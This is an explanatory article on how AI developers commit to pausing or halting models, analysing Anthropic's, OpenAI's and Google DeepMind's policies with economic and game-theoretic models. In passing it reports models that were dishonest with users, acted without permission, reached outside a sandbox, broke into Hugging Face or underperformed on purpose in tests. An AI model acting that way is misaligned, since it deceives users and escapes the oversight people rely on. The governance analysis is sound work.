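# How organisations commit themselves to pausing or stopping AI systems: governing documents, protected reviewers and budgets

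## What a commitment to pause is, and why it is hard to keep

A commitment to pause is a promise, usually in writing, that an organisation will halt work on an AI system if certain conditions arise. Several companies that build advanced AI have published such promises as part of longer policies on catastrophic risk. The promises differ in what they cover, who may invoke them and what happens to a company that ignores them. All are hard to keep because a company gives up almost nothing by making the promise but may have to give up a great deal to honour it, a problem much older than AI.

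### Pausing and stopping

A pause is a temporary halt that an organisation expects to end once it has met some condition, such as repairing a fault or adding a safeguard. A stop has no planned resumption. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a stop and a pause at OpenAI. The company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was not always honest with users about what it had done and sometimes acted without their permission. It had also paused training of its most powerful models until it was confident that it had fixed a flaw in its network settings.

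A commitment to pause or stop needs to specify the activity it covers, because a developer can halt one activity and continue others. Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. Internal use is whatever the developer's own staff do with the model, such as testing it or having it write code. Release makes the model available to customers or the public, and withdrawal ends that access.

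If a promise covers only release, the company can still train a model and use it in-house, and some of the danger arises during that training and use. OpenAI suspended training because of a flaw that came to light when a model under test, which was supposed to have no internet access, got answers from an outside chatbot. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accordingly lists a two-week pause in one kind of training separately from a halt to certain internal uses of its most advanced models.

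Withdrawing a model usually counts as a stop, though it can turn out to be temporary. In June 2026 a letter from the US government imposing export controls forced Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to take its leading models offline. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes the three weeks of work with government agencies that followed. Anthropic had made no promise that required the halt, but the case shows that a withdrawal takes away something customers already rely on, whereas a delayed release only makes them wait.

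### Where the promise sits

A promise to pause usually appears in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities require which safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. A company writes its own framework and can rewrite it unless something else prevents the change.

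A commitment to pause may rest on the company's board or its charter. The board of directors is a small group, usually elected by shareholders, that has final authority over how the company is run and appoints and dismisses the chief executive. The corporate charter is the legal document that creates the company and sets out its purpose, its classes of shares and the basic division of power. Changing it generally takes a formal vote of the board and the shareholders, so a promise written there is harder to undo than one in a policy. Some AI developers are public benefit corporations, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. That status gives directors room to accept a costly pause but doesn't by itself oblige them to order one.

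### Why a sound plan comes undone

A company may sincerely believe today that it should pause if its models reach some dangerous level of ability. When a model reaches that level, the company may believe just as sincerely that it should continue. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, meaning that it looks best when the company makes it but not when the company has to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened in between.

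The classic account concerns government policy. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) imagined a government with a fixed goal that everyone agrees on and full knowledge of what its actions will do and when. They showed that if this government picks the best available action at each moment, it generally achieves its goal less well than if it had followed a suitable rule.

One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build houses. If people were sure that the government would never put up dams and levees, nobody would build. But people know that once the houses exist, it will be sensible to protect them. So they build, and the army's engineers put up the levees. Each decision is reasonable, but the result is the one the government wanted to avoid. A law against building on the plain would have prevented it.

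Their two-period algebra shows where the loss comes from. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's choices in the first and second periods, x₁ and x₂ the public's choices, and S the measure of social benefit, which depends on all four. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how the public responds. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends on the policy they expect in the second period. A government that chooses π₂ afresh when the second period arrives treats x₁ as settled, and so it solves

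∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could fix π₂ from the start would also count its influence on what people do in the first period:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0.

The two answers agree only if the added term is zero, either because later policy has no effect on earlier behaviour or because the change in behaviour makes no difference to S. Patents are a familiar case where it is not zero. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but few people would recommend that, because inventors would expect it and have less reason to invent.

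This problem arises even though Kydland and Prescott's policymaker weighs the whole future at every step. When the time comes to choose, nothing makes the policymaker care about how expectations of that choice shaped what people did earlier.

A promise to pause can influence people long before any trigger (the written condition that requires a pause or stop decision) is met. A researcher may join the company because of it, a legislator may see less need for a law, and a rival may copy it. By the time the trigger is met, they have already acted, so the company has had most of the benefit of promising but none of the losses from pausing. A director who weighs only future consequences therefore has a reason to carry on.

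A company that abandons a pause because new tests show the feared capability is harmless is responding to new information, which is different from time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott handle uncertainty by letting each decision in the plan depend on what people can observe at the time. A company can do the same by writing foreseeable exceptions into its pause commitment in advance. Unforeseen developments are still a real argument for flexibility, but an awkward one, because a company that has merely lost its resolve will also say that circumstances have changed.

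### Commitment devices

The law against building on the flood plain is a commitment device, an arrangement made now that penalises breaking a promise later or makes it impossible. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic two decades before Kydland and Prescott. His *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so he will not pay it, and the seller can see that.

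Schelling pointed out that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. How well the bet works therefore depends on how hard the third party is to reach or persuade. Schelling suggested betting with many people at once, so that reaching and persuading them all would cost too much. A promise to pause has a similar weakness if an investor, or anyone else who gains if the company proceeds, can waive the penalty.

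A company can also stake its reputation on a promise to pause, and Schelling thought reputation was sometimes the only thing available to stake. The company risks its reputation only if outsiders know about the promise and can tell whether it was kept. Outsiders can check a pause on releasing models more easily than a pause on training them, because a release is public, while a training run inside the company's own data centres may leave no public trace.

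Schelling's buyer binds himself to gain an advantage over someone else, whereas an organisation that promises to pause is partly guarding against itself. The philosopher Jon Elster has written most about that second case. His *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003) discusses the traditional idea of precommitment as a calm decision that forestalls impassioned ones later. The usual example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, a board member used the same image, contrasting the new, more flexible policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Semafor reported.

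Elster came to doubt how well the image of Ulysses tied to the mast applies to political bodies. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he rejects the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding, and points out that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. The same doubt applies to companies. Founders or safety staff may draft a pause promise, and the executives who must honour it may have arrived later and never agreed with it. One group is then binding another, and the second group has good reason to look for a way out.

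A commitment to pause influences outsiders only if they find it credible, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines as believing that whoever made the commitment will follow through. The usual ways of earning that belief all have known defects. *Conditional Recall* (2025), which surveys commitment devices, notes that contracts leave cases unspecified and are expensive to enforce, and that reputation works only when monitoring is accurate and the players are patient. A company may not be patient if it expects the next year or two to decide its place in the industry.

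### A condition for keeping the promise

A single inequality can hold these pieces together. It is an illustration devised here, with invented numbers, and comes from none of the works above. A decision-maker honours a pause if

C ≤ H + qP.

C is the loss from pausing, as the decision-maker sees it at that moment. H is the harm from going ahead that the decision-maker takes into account. P is the penalty for breaking the promise, and q is the chance that someone notices the breach. The left side is the loss from pausing and the right side is the expected loss from carrying on, all in the same units.

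If C = 80, H = 50 and P = 60, the decision-maker doesn't think the harm alone justifies the pause, so the penalty has to make up the remaining 30.

| Situation | C | H + qP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach is hard to notice (q = 0.3) | 80 | 50 + 18 = 68 | The promise breaks |
| A breach is easier to notice (q = 0.6) | 80 | 50 + 36 = 86 | The promise holds |
| A breach is hard to notice, but the company has set money aside | 65 | 50 + 18 = 68 | The promise holds |

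The tipping point is q = 0.5. With q still at 0.3, the promise would also hold if the penalty rose from 60 to 100, or if the decision-maker came to count the harm as 62 instead of 50. But better detection isn't always enough. If competition pushed C up to 120, the right side would be only 110 even if discovery were certain, and the company would go ahead.

Governing documents, the texts that fix an organisation's powers and duties, mainly affect the penalty for breaking a commitment to pause. They can attach a legal or financial consequence to a breach, or make the promise public so that breaking it is embarrassing. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's pause commitment had raised the reputational stakes of deploying a model without adequate safeguards, since doing so would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly regulators. They also say that they had thought an actual pause unlikely,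 which implies that they expected the penalty, given the chance of a breach being noticed, to be too small to outweigh the gain from continuing. Clear drafting also makes a breach more likely to be noticed, because it is hard to tell whether a vague promise has been broken.

Reviewers, the people or bodies who judge whether a system is safe enough to go ahead with, affect q when they can see what the company is doing and tell someone who matters. They also affect H, because a director who has read a careful account of how a model could cause a disaster is likely to count more of the harm than one who has seen only the sales forecast.

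Budgets can lower C, the cost of a halt as it looks to the person deciding. A halt uses staff time and computing power even when it has been budgeted for, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security standards it adopted in the summer of 2026. But a company that has already set money aside for a halt doesn't have to find it in the middle of one.

The inequality predicts whether a promise will hold, not whether the pause is wise. H includes only the harm the decision-maker counts, which may be a small part of what the public would suffer, so a company can break its promise even when the pause is badly needed. A company might also honour a pause that protects nobody if the penalty for breaking it is heavy enough.

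The terms also affect one another. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic justified rewriting its framework partly on the grounds that reaching a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. A high C therefore makes a pause harder to accept once the trigger is met, and also gives the people who run the tests a reason not to find that it has been met.

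## What a pause clause has to say

A clause that commits an organisation to a pause has to state what triggers the pause, which activities must halt, who judges whether the trigger has been met, how long that judge may take, what happens while the evidence is unclear, and what allows work to resume. If the clause omits any of these, the organisation has to decide it after the danger has appeared, when it has the most to gain from a lenient answer.

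Four published texts show how companies have handled this. Two are companies' own safety frameworks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The third, the Seoul commitments, is a set of voluntary promises by 16 companies that the British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces them in full. The fourth, OpenAI's Charter, is a 2018 statement of principles. It contains the stop-and-assist clause, in which OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGORA's *OpenAI Charter* defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

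| Part of the clause | OpenAI's framework | Google DeepMind's framework | Seoul commitments | Stop-and-assist clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches a Critical capability | A model reaches a Critical Capability Level | Risk reaches a threshold that each company sets | A safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI |
| Activities | Further development | Release and some internal use | Development and deployment | Competing with the rival |
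| Judge | Chief executive or a delegate, with advice | "Appropriate governance function" | The company | Not stated |
| Unclear evidence | Overall judgement | Mostly overall judgement | Not stated | Not stated |
| Deadline | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Resuming | Safeguards specified | Remaining risk acceptable | Risk kept below the threshold | Not stated |

OpenAI's framework is version 2, from April 2025, and was still in force in September 2026. That month, Not For Private Gain (2026), which tracks OpenAI's compliance with the terms of its 2025 restructuring, criticised the company for not updating it. OpenAI (2026) wrote a second framework to meet new legal requirements but kept the first as "the foundation". Google DeepMind's framework is version 3.1, from April 2026. The UK government added more companies to the Seoul list in February 2025.

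The Charter's standing is less clear. Euronews (2026) found that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside for another project. But the restructuring terms require OpenAI's public benefit corporation to adopt the Charter, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the promise to step aside still holds.

### The trigger

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies, lists capability thresholds among the parts they share. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new safeguards. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. A High capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the company must have safeguards in place before release. A Critical capability creates a new route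 to severe harm with no ready precedent, and the company must halt only at this level. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

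A threshold can sound exact but leave out the number needed to apply it. OpenAI's High threshold for biology refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical essay on the new version, points out that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them, and also calls the High cyber threshold vague. Two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed such a threshold.

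A numerical threshold can trigger a pause too late. Under OpenAI's framework, self-improvement is Critical if AI produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. By then the company would have been moving at a dangerous speed for months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which is much harder to measure. Google DeepMind has a similar level for accelerated AI research, which a model reaches only after its use has substantially sped up progress.

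A more recent proposal would tie thresholds to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive and president want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level, using perplexity alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A precise number is a poor trigger for a pause if a model can become dangerous without that number changing. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published.

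The stop-and-assist clause has the loosest trigger of the four. The Charter leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" and gives only a typical example, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would have to conclude that a competitor was both trustworthy and likely to win, but the clause includes no method for judging either.

### Which activities halt

For a model at Critical, the only instruction in OpenAI's framework is to "halt further development". That could mean to stop training the model, training its successors, or using it internally to write code. In August 2026 OpenAI thought that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical cyber threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused only those internal activities involving Astra that didn't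 yet meet stricter security requirements. That may have been sensible, but the company chose it after the problem had arisen, and the framework gave outsiders no way to tell whether the pause was enough.

Google DeepMind's framework is more exact and much narrower. If a model could help people cause severe harm, the company must reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before releasing it externally, but not before using it internally or developing it further. For models that can speed up AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal uses, such as automating that research, but not further development. Training depends only on whether the company judges its security against model theft adequate. In the Seoul text, which goes furthest, companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep the risk below their thresholds.

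A very broad halt can also do damage, because staff may need to run the model to find out what is wrong with it. When OpenAI moved its paused work to more secure systems in August, it moved safety and alignment work first. A clause therefore needs an exception for testing and repair, with limits on what the model can access.

### Who judges

If nobody in particular has to decide, everyone can reasonably wait for someone else to do it. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI on fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without people. In the quoted passages, the company says that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely" and that the decision must depend on human control and "informed democratic choices". This sounds like a commitment to wait, but the quoted words don't identify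 anyone who would decide that the wait was over.

Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The person who has to answer for a delayed product therefore also decides whether to delay it, though a committee of the board oversees these decisions and the board can reverse them.

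Google DeepMind's framework leaves approval to an "appropriate governance function" without naming it. Its governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

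### Unclear evidence and deadlines

Tests of dangerous capabilities are rarely conclusive. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, because the testers gave it poor tools, or because it underperformed on purpose. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model underperforms on purpose, the framework suggests using a cautious upper estimate of its ability. But for ordinary uncertainty it relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which does not specify whether to err towards overestimating or underestimating the model's ability.

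On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. Agents from the tests later broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A rule that unexplained activity halts a test would have required those who wanted to continue to justify doing so.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind for its training and testing systems. If automated monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule specifies a trigger, a judge, a deadline and a default. Because the default is to pause, nobody gains by prolonging the investigation.

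Neither safety framework has a comparable rule for decisions about a whole model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for more research before it makes a recommendation, but the framework sets no limit on how long that may take and has no rule on whether training continues in the meantime. The fast track for emergencies has no time limit either. In Astra's case, 25 days passed between the announcement that a Critical capability was possible and the finding that the model had one. OpenAI restricted some work during that period, but its framework did not require it to stop the rest.

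### What allows work to resume

OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at the Critical level "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet the required standard. Taken literally, this means the halt ends once somebody has written the safeguards down. Elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, which is better but hard to check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this wording would suit any capability level and doesn't state how confident the company has to be.

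A condition for resuming needs a pass mark that the company sets before it sees the results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests designed to tempt the models into attacking nearby security systems, Astra never tried to, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of them. But the announcement doesn't give the score that would have kept Astra on hold, so a reader can't tell whether a refusal rate of 80% would also have passed.

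### The incentive not to declare

As Williams and Freund reported, Anthropic's earlier framework had given it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a costly threshold. The inequality C ≤ H + qP, which sets the loss from pausing against the harm counted plus the expected penalty, can show how strong that incentive is. It assumes that the decision-maker knows the model is dangerous. Suppose instead that there is only a probability, r. Declaring costs C either way, while the harm and the penalty follow only if the danger is real. The decision-maker then declares only if

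C ≤ r(H + qP), which means r ≥ C / (H + qP).

With the same invented numbers as before (C = 80, H = 50, q = 0.6 and P = 60), r has to be at least 80/86 (about 93%). At 90%, a company would say nothing, even though it would honour its promise if it were certain.

This can happen without anyone lying. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has discretion over when to order deeper tests of a model whose automated scores suggest that it is near Critical. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold a little below each Critical Capability Level as an early warning. If a model reaches the alert threshold, the company may move the threshold, provided it judges that the risk is acceptable and the Critical level is still distant. An honest team may have good reasons to do that, but a team could also do it because it is under pressure to ship.

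OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that developers don't always follow the incentive. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about the model on the night of 6 August and published it the next day, although this meant pausing work. The firm finding came on 1 September, four days after OpenAI had restarted its large training run and in the same post in which it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. By then the finding was much less disruptive. One case can't settle the point, but OpenAI was quick to admit uncertainty and made the firm finding only when it was ready to proceed. This is a reason to require a halt as soon as a developer is uncertain, without waiting for a firm finding.

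Another remedy is to require a safety finding before work can go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The company has since begun requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Under such a rule, a company that makes no finding has to wait. It still has an incentive to accept weak documentation, so the reviews also need set criteria for passing.

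### Thresholds that arrive before their safeguards

OpenAI's framework lists safeguards for High capabilities but leaves those for Critical capabilities to a later version. In April 2025 the company had no Critical model and wrote that it expected to update the framework before it had one. But the old text still applied when it found Astra to be Critical. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised safeguards "at the moment of need" when it should have drawn on existing standards.

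The gap also weakened the requirement to stop development, which is the strictest in OpenAI's framework. That requirement applies to a model that has reached Critical and lasts until OpenAI has specified the safeguards. In August OpenAI had found only that it couldn't rule out the capability. When it later made the firm finding, it described the safeguards in the same announcement. Read literally, the requirement may never have applied. OpenAI did pause a good deal of work, but not because this requirement obliged it to.

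Google DeepMind deliberately postpones some of these decisions. According to its framework, the company can't always foresee which protections will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them when a model reaches the relevant level. That argument is fair for techniques, since security measures listed in 2024 might have been useless against a 2026 model. It is less persuasive for the rest of the clause, because a company can decide years ahead who must approve the safeguards, what kind of tests they must pass, and that work stays halted until they pass.

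### A model clause

The following wording is an illustration, not a text that any company has adopted.

1. This clause applies when evaluators report that a model has a listed dangerous capability or that they cannot rule it out.
2. From the time of that report, the company stops training the model, stops using it internally and does not release it. Staff may continue testing and repair work on systems with no internet access.
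3. A named review panel decides within 14 days whether the model has the capability. Executives may give evidence to the panel but may not overrule it.
4. If the panel cannot rule out the capability by the deadline, it treats the model as having it.
5. Work resumes when the panel rules out the capability in writing, or confirms that the safeguards have passed tests whose pass marks the company published beforehand. If no such safeguards exist, the halt continues.

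Suppose evaluators report on 7 August 2026, as OpenAI did, that they cannot rule out a Critical cyber capability. Training and internal use stop that day, while isolated testing continues. If the panel hasn't settled the question by 21 August, it has to treat the model as Critical. OpenAI made that finding about Astra eleven days later. A large training run could still restart on 28 August, but only if the safeguards had passed tests with published pass marks.

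The clause also changes the calculation for an executive who is tempted to suppress the evaluators' report. Ignoring an unclear result is now a breach whether or not the model proves dangerous, so the condition becomes C ≤ rH + qP. If the full pause still costs 80, r has to reach 88%, only slightly down from 93%. But the report itself commits the company only to a two-week halt. If that costs 30, the expected penalty of 36 outweighs it without counting any harm. An executive who sees an even chance that the halt will continue, at a further cost of 50, would put the expected cost at 55, and r would have to be at least 38%.

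The phrase "cannot rule out" is the weak point. If tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability, careful evaluators may never be able to rule anything out, and every strong new model would trigger a halt. The company would then press the evaluators to be less careful. The clause needs to define the phrase so that evaluators may rule out a capability only if the model's best score, plus a safety margin published in advance, stays below a set mark. With a mark of 50% and a margin of 15 points, a model that scores 30% may proceed, while one that scores 40% has to halt until the panel decides.

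## Clauses that depend on what rivals do

The model clause above does not mention competitors, so few companies would accept it. A developer that pauses alone falls behind, and if its rivals are less careful, the public may be no safer. Anthropic used to promise a pause unless a rival raced ahead. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay its work only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful too.

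### From an implied pause to an escape clause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic can't keep up with its own safety procedures.

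The policy also had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through its versions. At first it was very narrow. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Under version 2.0, of October 2024, an ordinary competitor could trigger the clause. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

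So Anthropic could act on a forecast, without waiting for a rival to build anything dangerous. Williams and Freund point out that the clause made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle. But the clause was in a footnote, many readers took the promise as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

Anthropic also changed the safeguards themselves. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, according to its version log (Anthropic, 2026).

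### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the implied promise to pause. It instead separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The unilateral part is modest and commits Anthropic to keeping protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3. These protections include filters on dangerous requests and controls on who can bypass the filters.

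The industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding. Developers of the most capable models should make a "strong argument" that those models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Making that argument would probably require security that can resist thieves working for a state. Anthropic will argue for these standards but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

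An appendix on competitors still contains promises to delay, which most headlines about the change left out. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could bring about two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
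| All close competitors can show that they contain the risk | To delay until it matches or exceeds their safety |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

The appendix does not cover the situation in the last row, even though Anthropic gave it as the reason for rewriting the policy. The other rows require "clear" or "strong" evidence about rivals, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which row applies.

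Version 3.0 also introduced two kinds of public document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from Anthropic's public models and its riskier internal ones, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify it. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety targets that Anthropic calls public goals and "not hard commitments". Anthropic has met some of them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months early.

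Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on marginal risk (the risk a system adds beyond what rivals' systems already create), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust is a separate body that can choose some of Anthropic's directors. In these cases, the report must also compare Anthropic's models with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

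The extra approval is worthwhile because developers can use marginal risk to justify almost any decision to proceed. Suppose five developers each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that the other four already account for four points and that it adds only one. If all five proceed, the total is five points, which perhaps none of them would have accepted as the only developer.

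Anthropic revised the policy three more times that spring. Version 3.1, in April, made clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, a permission any company has without writing it down. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, effective 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

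### Was Anthropic right to drop it?

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For instance, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, a company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, had judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those levels so that they were easy to meet, but said this would undermine the policy's intent.

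Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said its biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund report that he also thought sufficient regulation looked unlikely.

Their own first reaction was negative. They argue that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable won't have that effect if the company proceeds anyway. They also worried that other companies would weaken their promises without becoming more transparent, and thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for very capable models.

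They ended up mildly in favour of Anthropic dropping the promise openly, rather than keeping it and either falling behind or using the escape clause. This was partly because a company using the escape clause would have an incentive to understate how much risk it was adding. But version 3.0 doesn't remove that incentive, since Anthropic can still justify proceeding by arguing that its marginal risk is small.

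The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also welcomes the candour but insists that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He thinks this makes later agreements harder, both between laboratories and with governments. This objection is serious because the policy's strongest promises now depend on cooperation, and rivals have to believe Anthropic will keep its word if they are to pause when it does.

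### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company lower the safeguards it requires for a kind of danger if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

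OpenAI's clause is tighter than Anthropic's old escape clause, because a forecast of what a rival will do isn't enough to invoke it and OpenAI must disclose when it does so. But the minimum safeguards it requires depend on the least careful developer. If a rival releases a dangerous model with no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective. The main restraint is then OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk, and a company under pressure may well conclude that its model adds little to that risk.

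### Two developers and a pause

A simple game shows when "I pause if you pause" can work. Developers A and B each choose to pause or continue. The numbers, which are invented, show how good each developer considers each outcome, counting profit, competitive position and whatever harm it takes into account. A's number comes first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
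| A continues | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

A and B would both rather pause together than race. But if B pauses, A gets 8 by continuing and only 6 by pausing, and if B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A does better by continuing in either case, and so does B, so they race and get 2 each, an outcome known as the prisoner's dilemma. If neither can see what the other is doing, each can promise to pause and then continue anyway.

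Now suppose that racing ahead alone is worth 4 instead of 8, perhaps because the developer fears a disaster caused by its own model. A then wants to pause if it is confident enough that B will. If p is the chance that B pauses, A pauses when

6p ≥ 4p + 2(1 − p), which means p ≥ 1/2.

A joint pause is now stable, but so is a race, because a developer that expects its rival to continue still does better by continuing. If each waits for proof that the other has stopped, both can keep racing without either breaking its commitment, so they need a shared signal to stop together.

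More rivals make this harder. If A needs five rivals to pause and gives each an independent 85% chance of pausing, the chance that all five pause is 44%.

Verification can rescue the promise even when racing alone is worth 8. Suppose A resumes work as soon as it discovers that B is cheating, and let u be the share of the pause that passes before then. If the payoffs build up evenly over time, cheating earns B

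8u + 2(1 − u) = 2 + 6u.

B earns 6 by keeping its word, so it has no reason to cheat if u is at most 2/3. In a six-month pause, this means B must expect A to discover any cheating within four months. If the lead were worth 14, the limit would be two months, so inspections have to detect cheating sooner when the lead is worth more.

Verification also has to prevent false alarms. Suppose two developers agree to pause for six months, but each month each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated, and resumes if it does. The pause then has only a 7% chance of lasting the full six months, even if neither cheats. If the error rate falls to 2%, the chance rises to 78%. A clause that lets a company resume because a rival seems "on track" to misbehave makes such errors more likely.

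The threat to resume must also be credible. If A thinks a race would be a catastrophe, worth −4 to each side, it would rather pause alone and get 0. B can then continue, knowing that A's fear of a race will keep it from resuming. A clause forcing A to resume would make the threat credible, but it would also commit A to doing something it considers disastrous.

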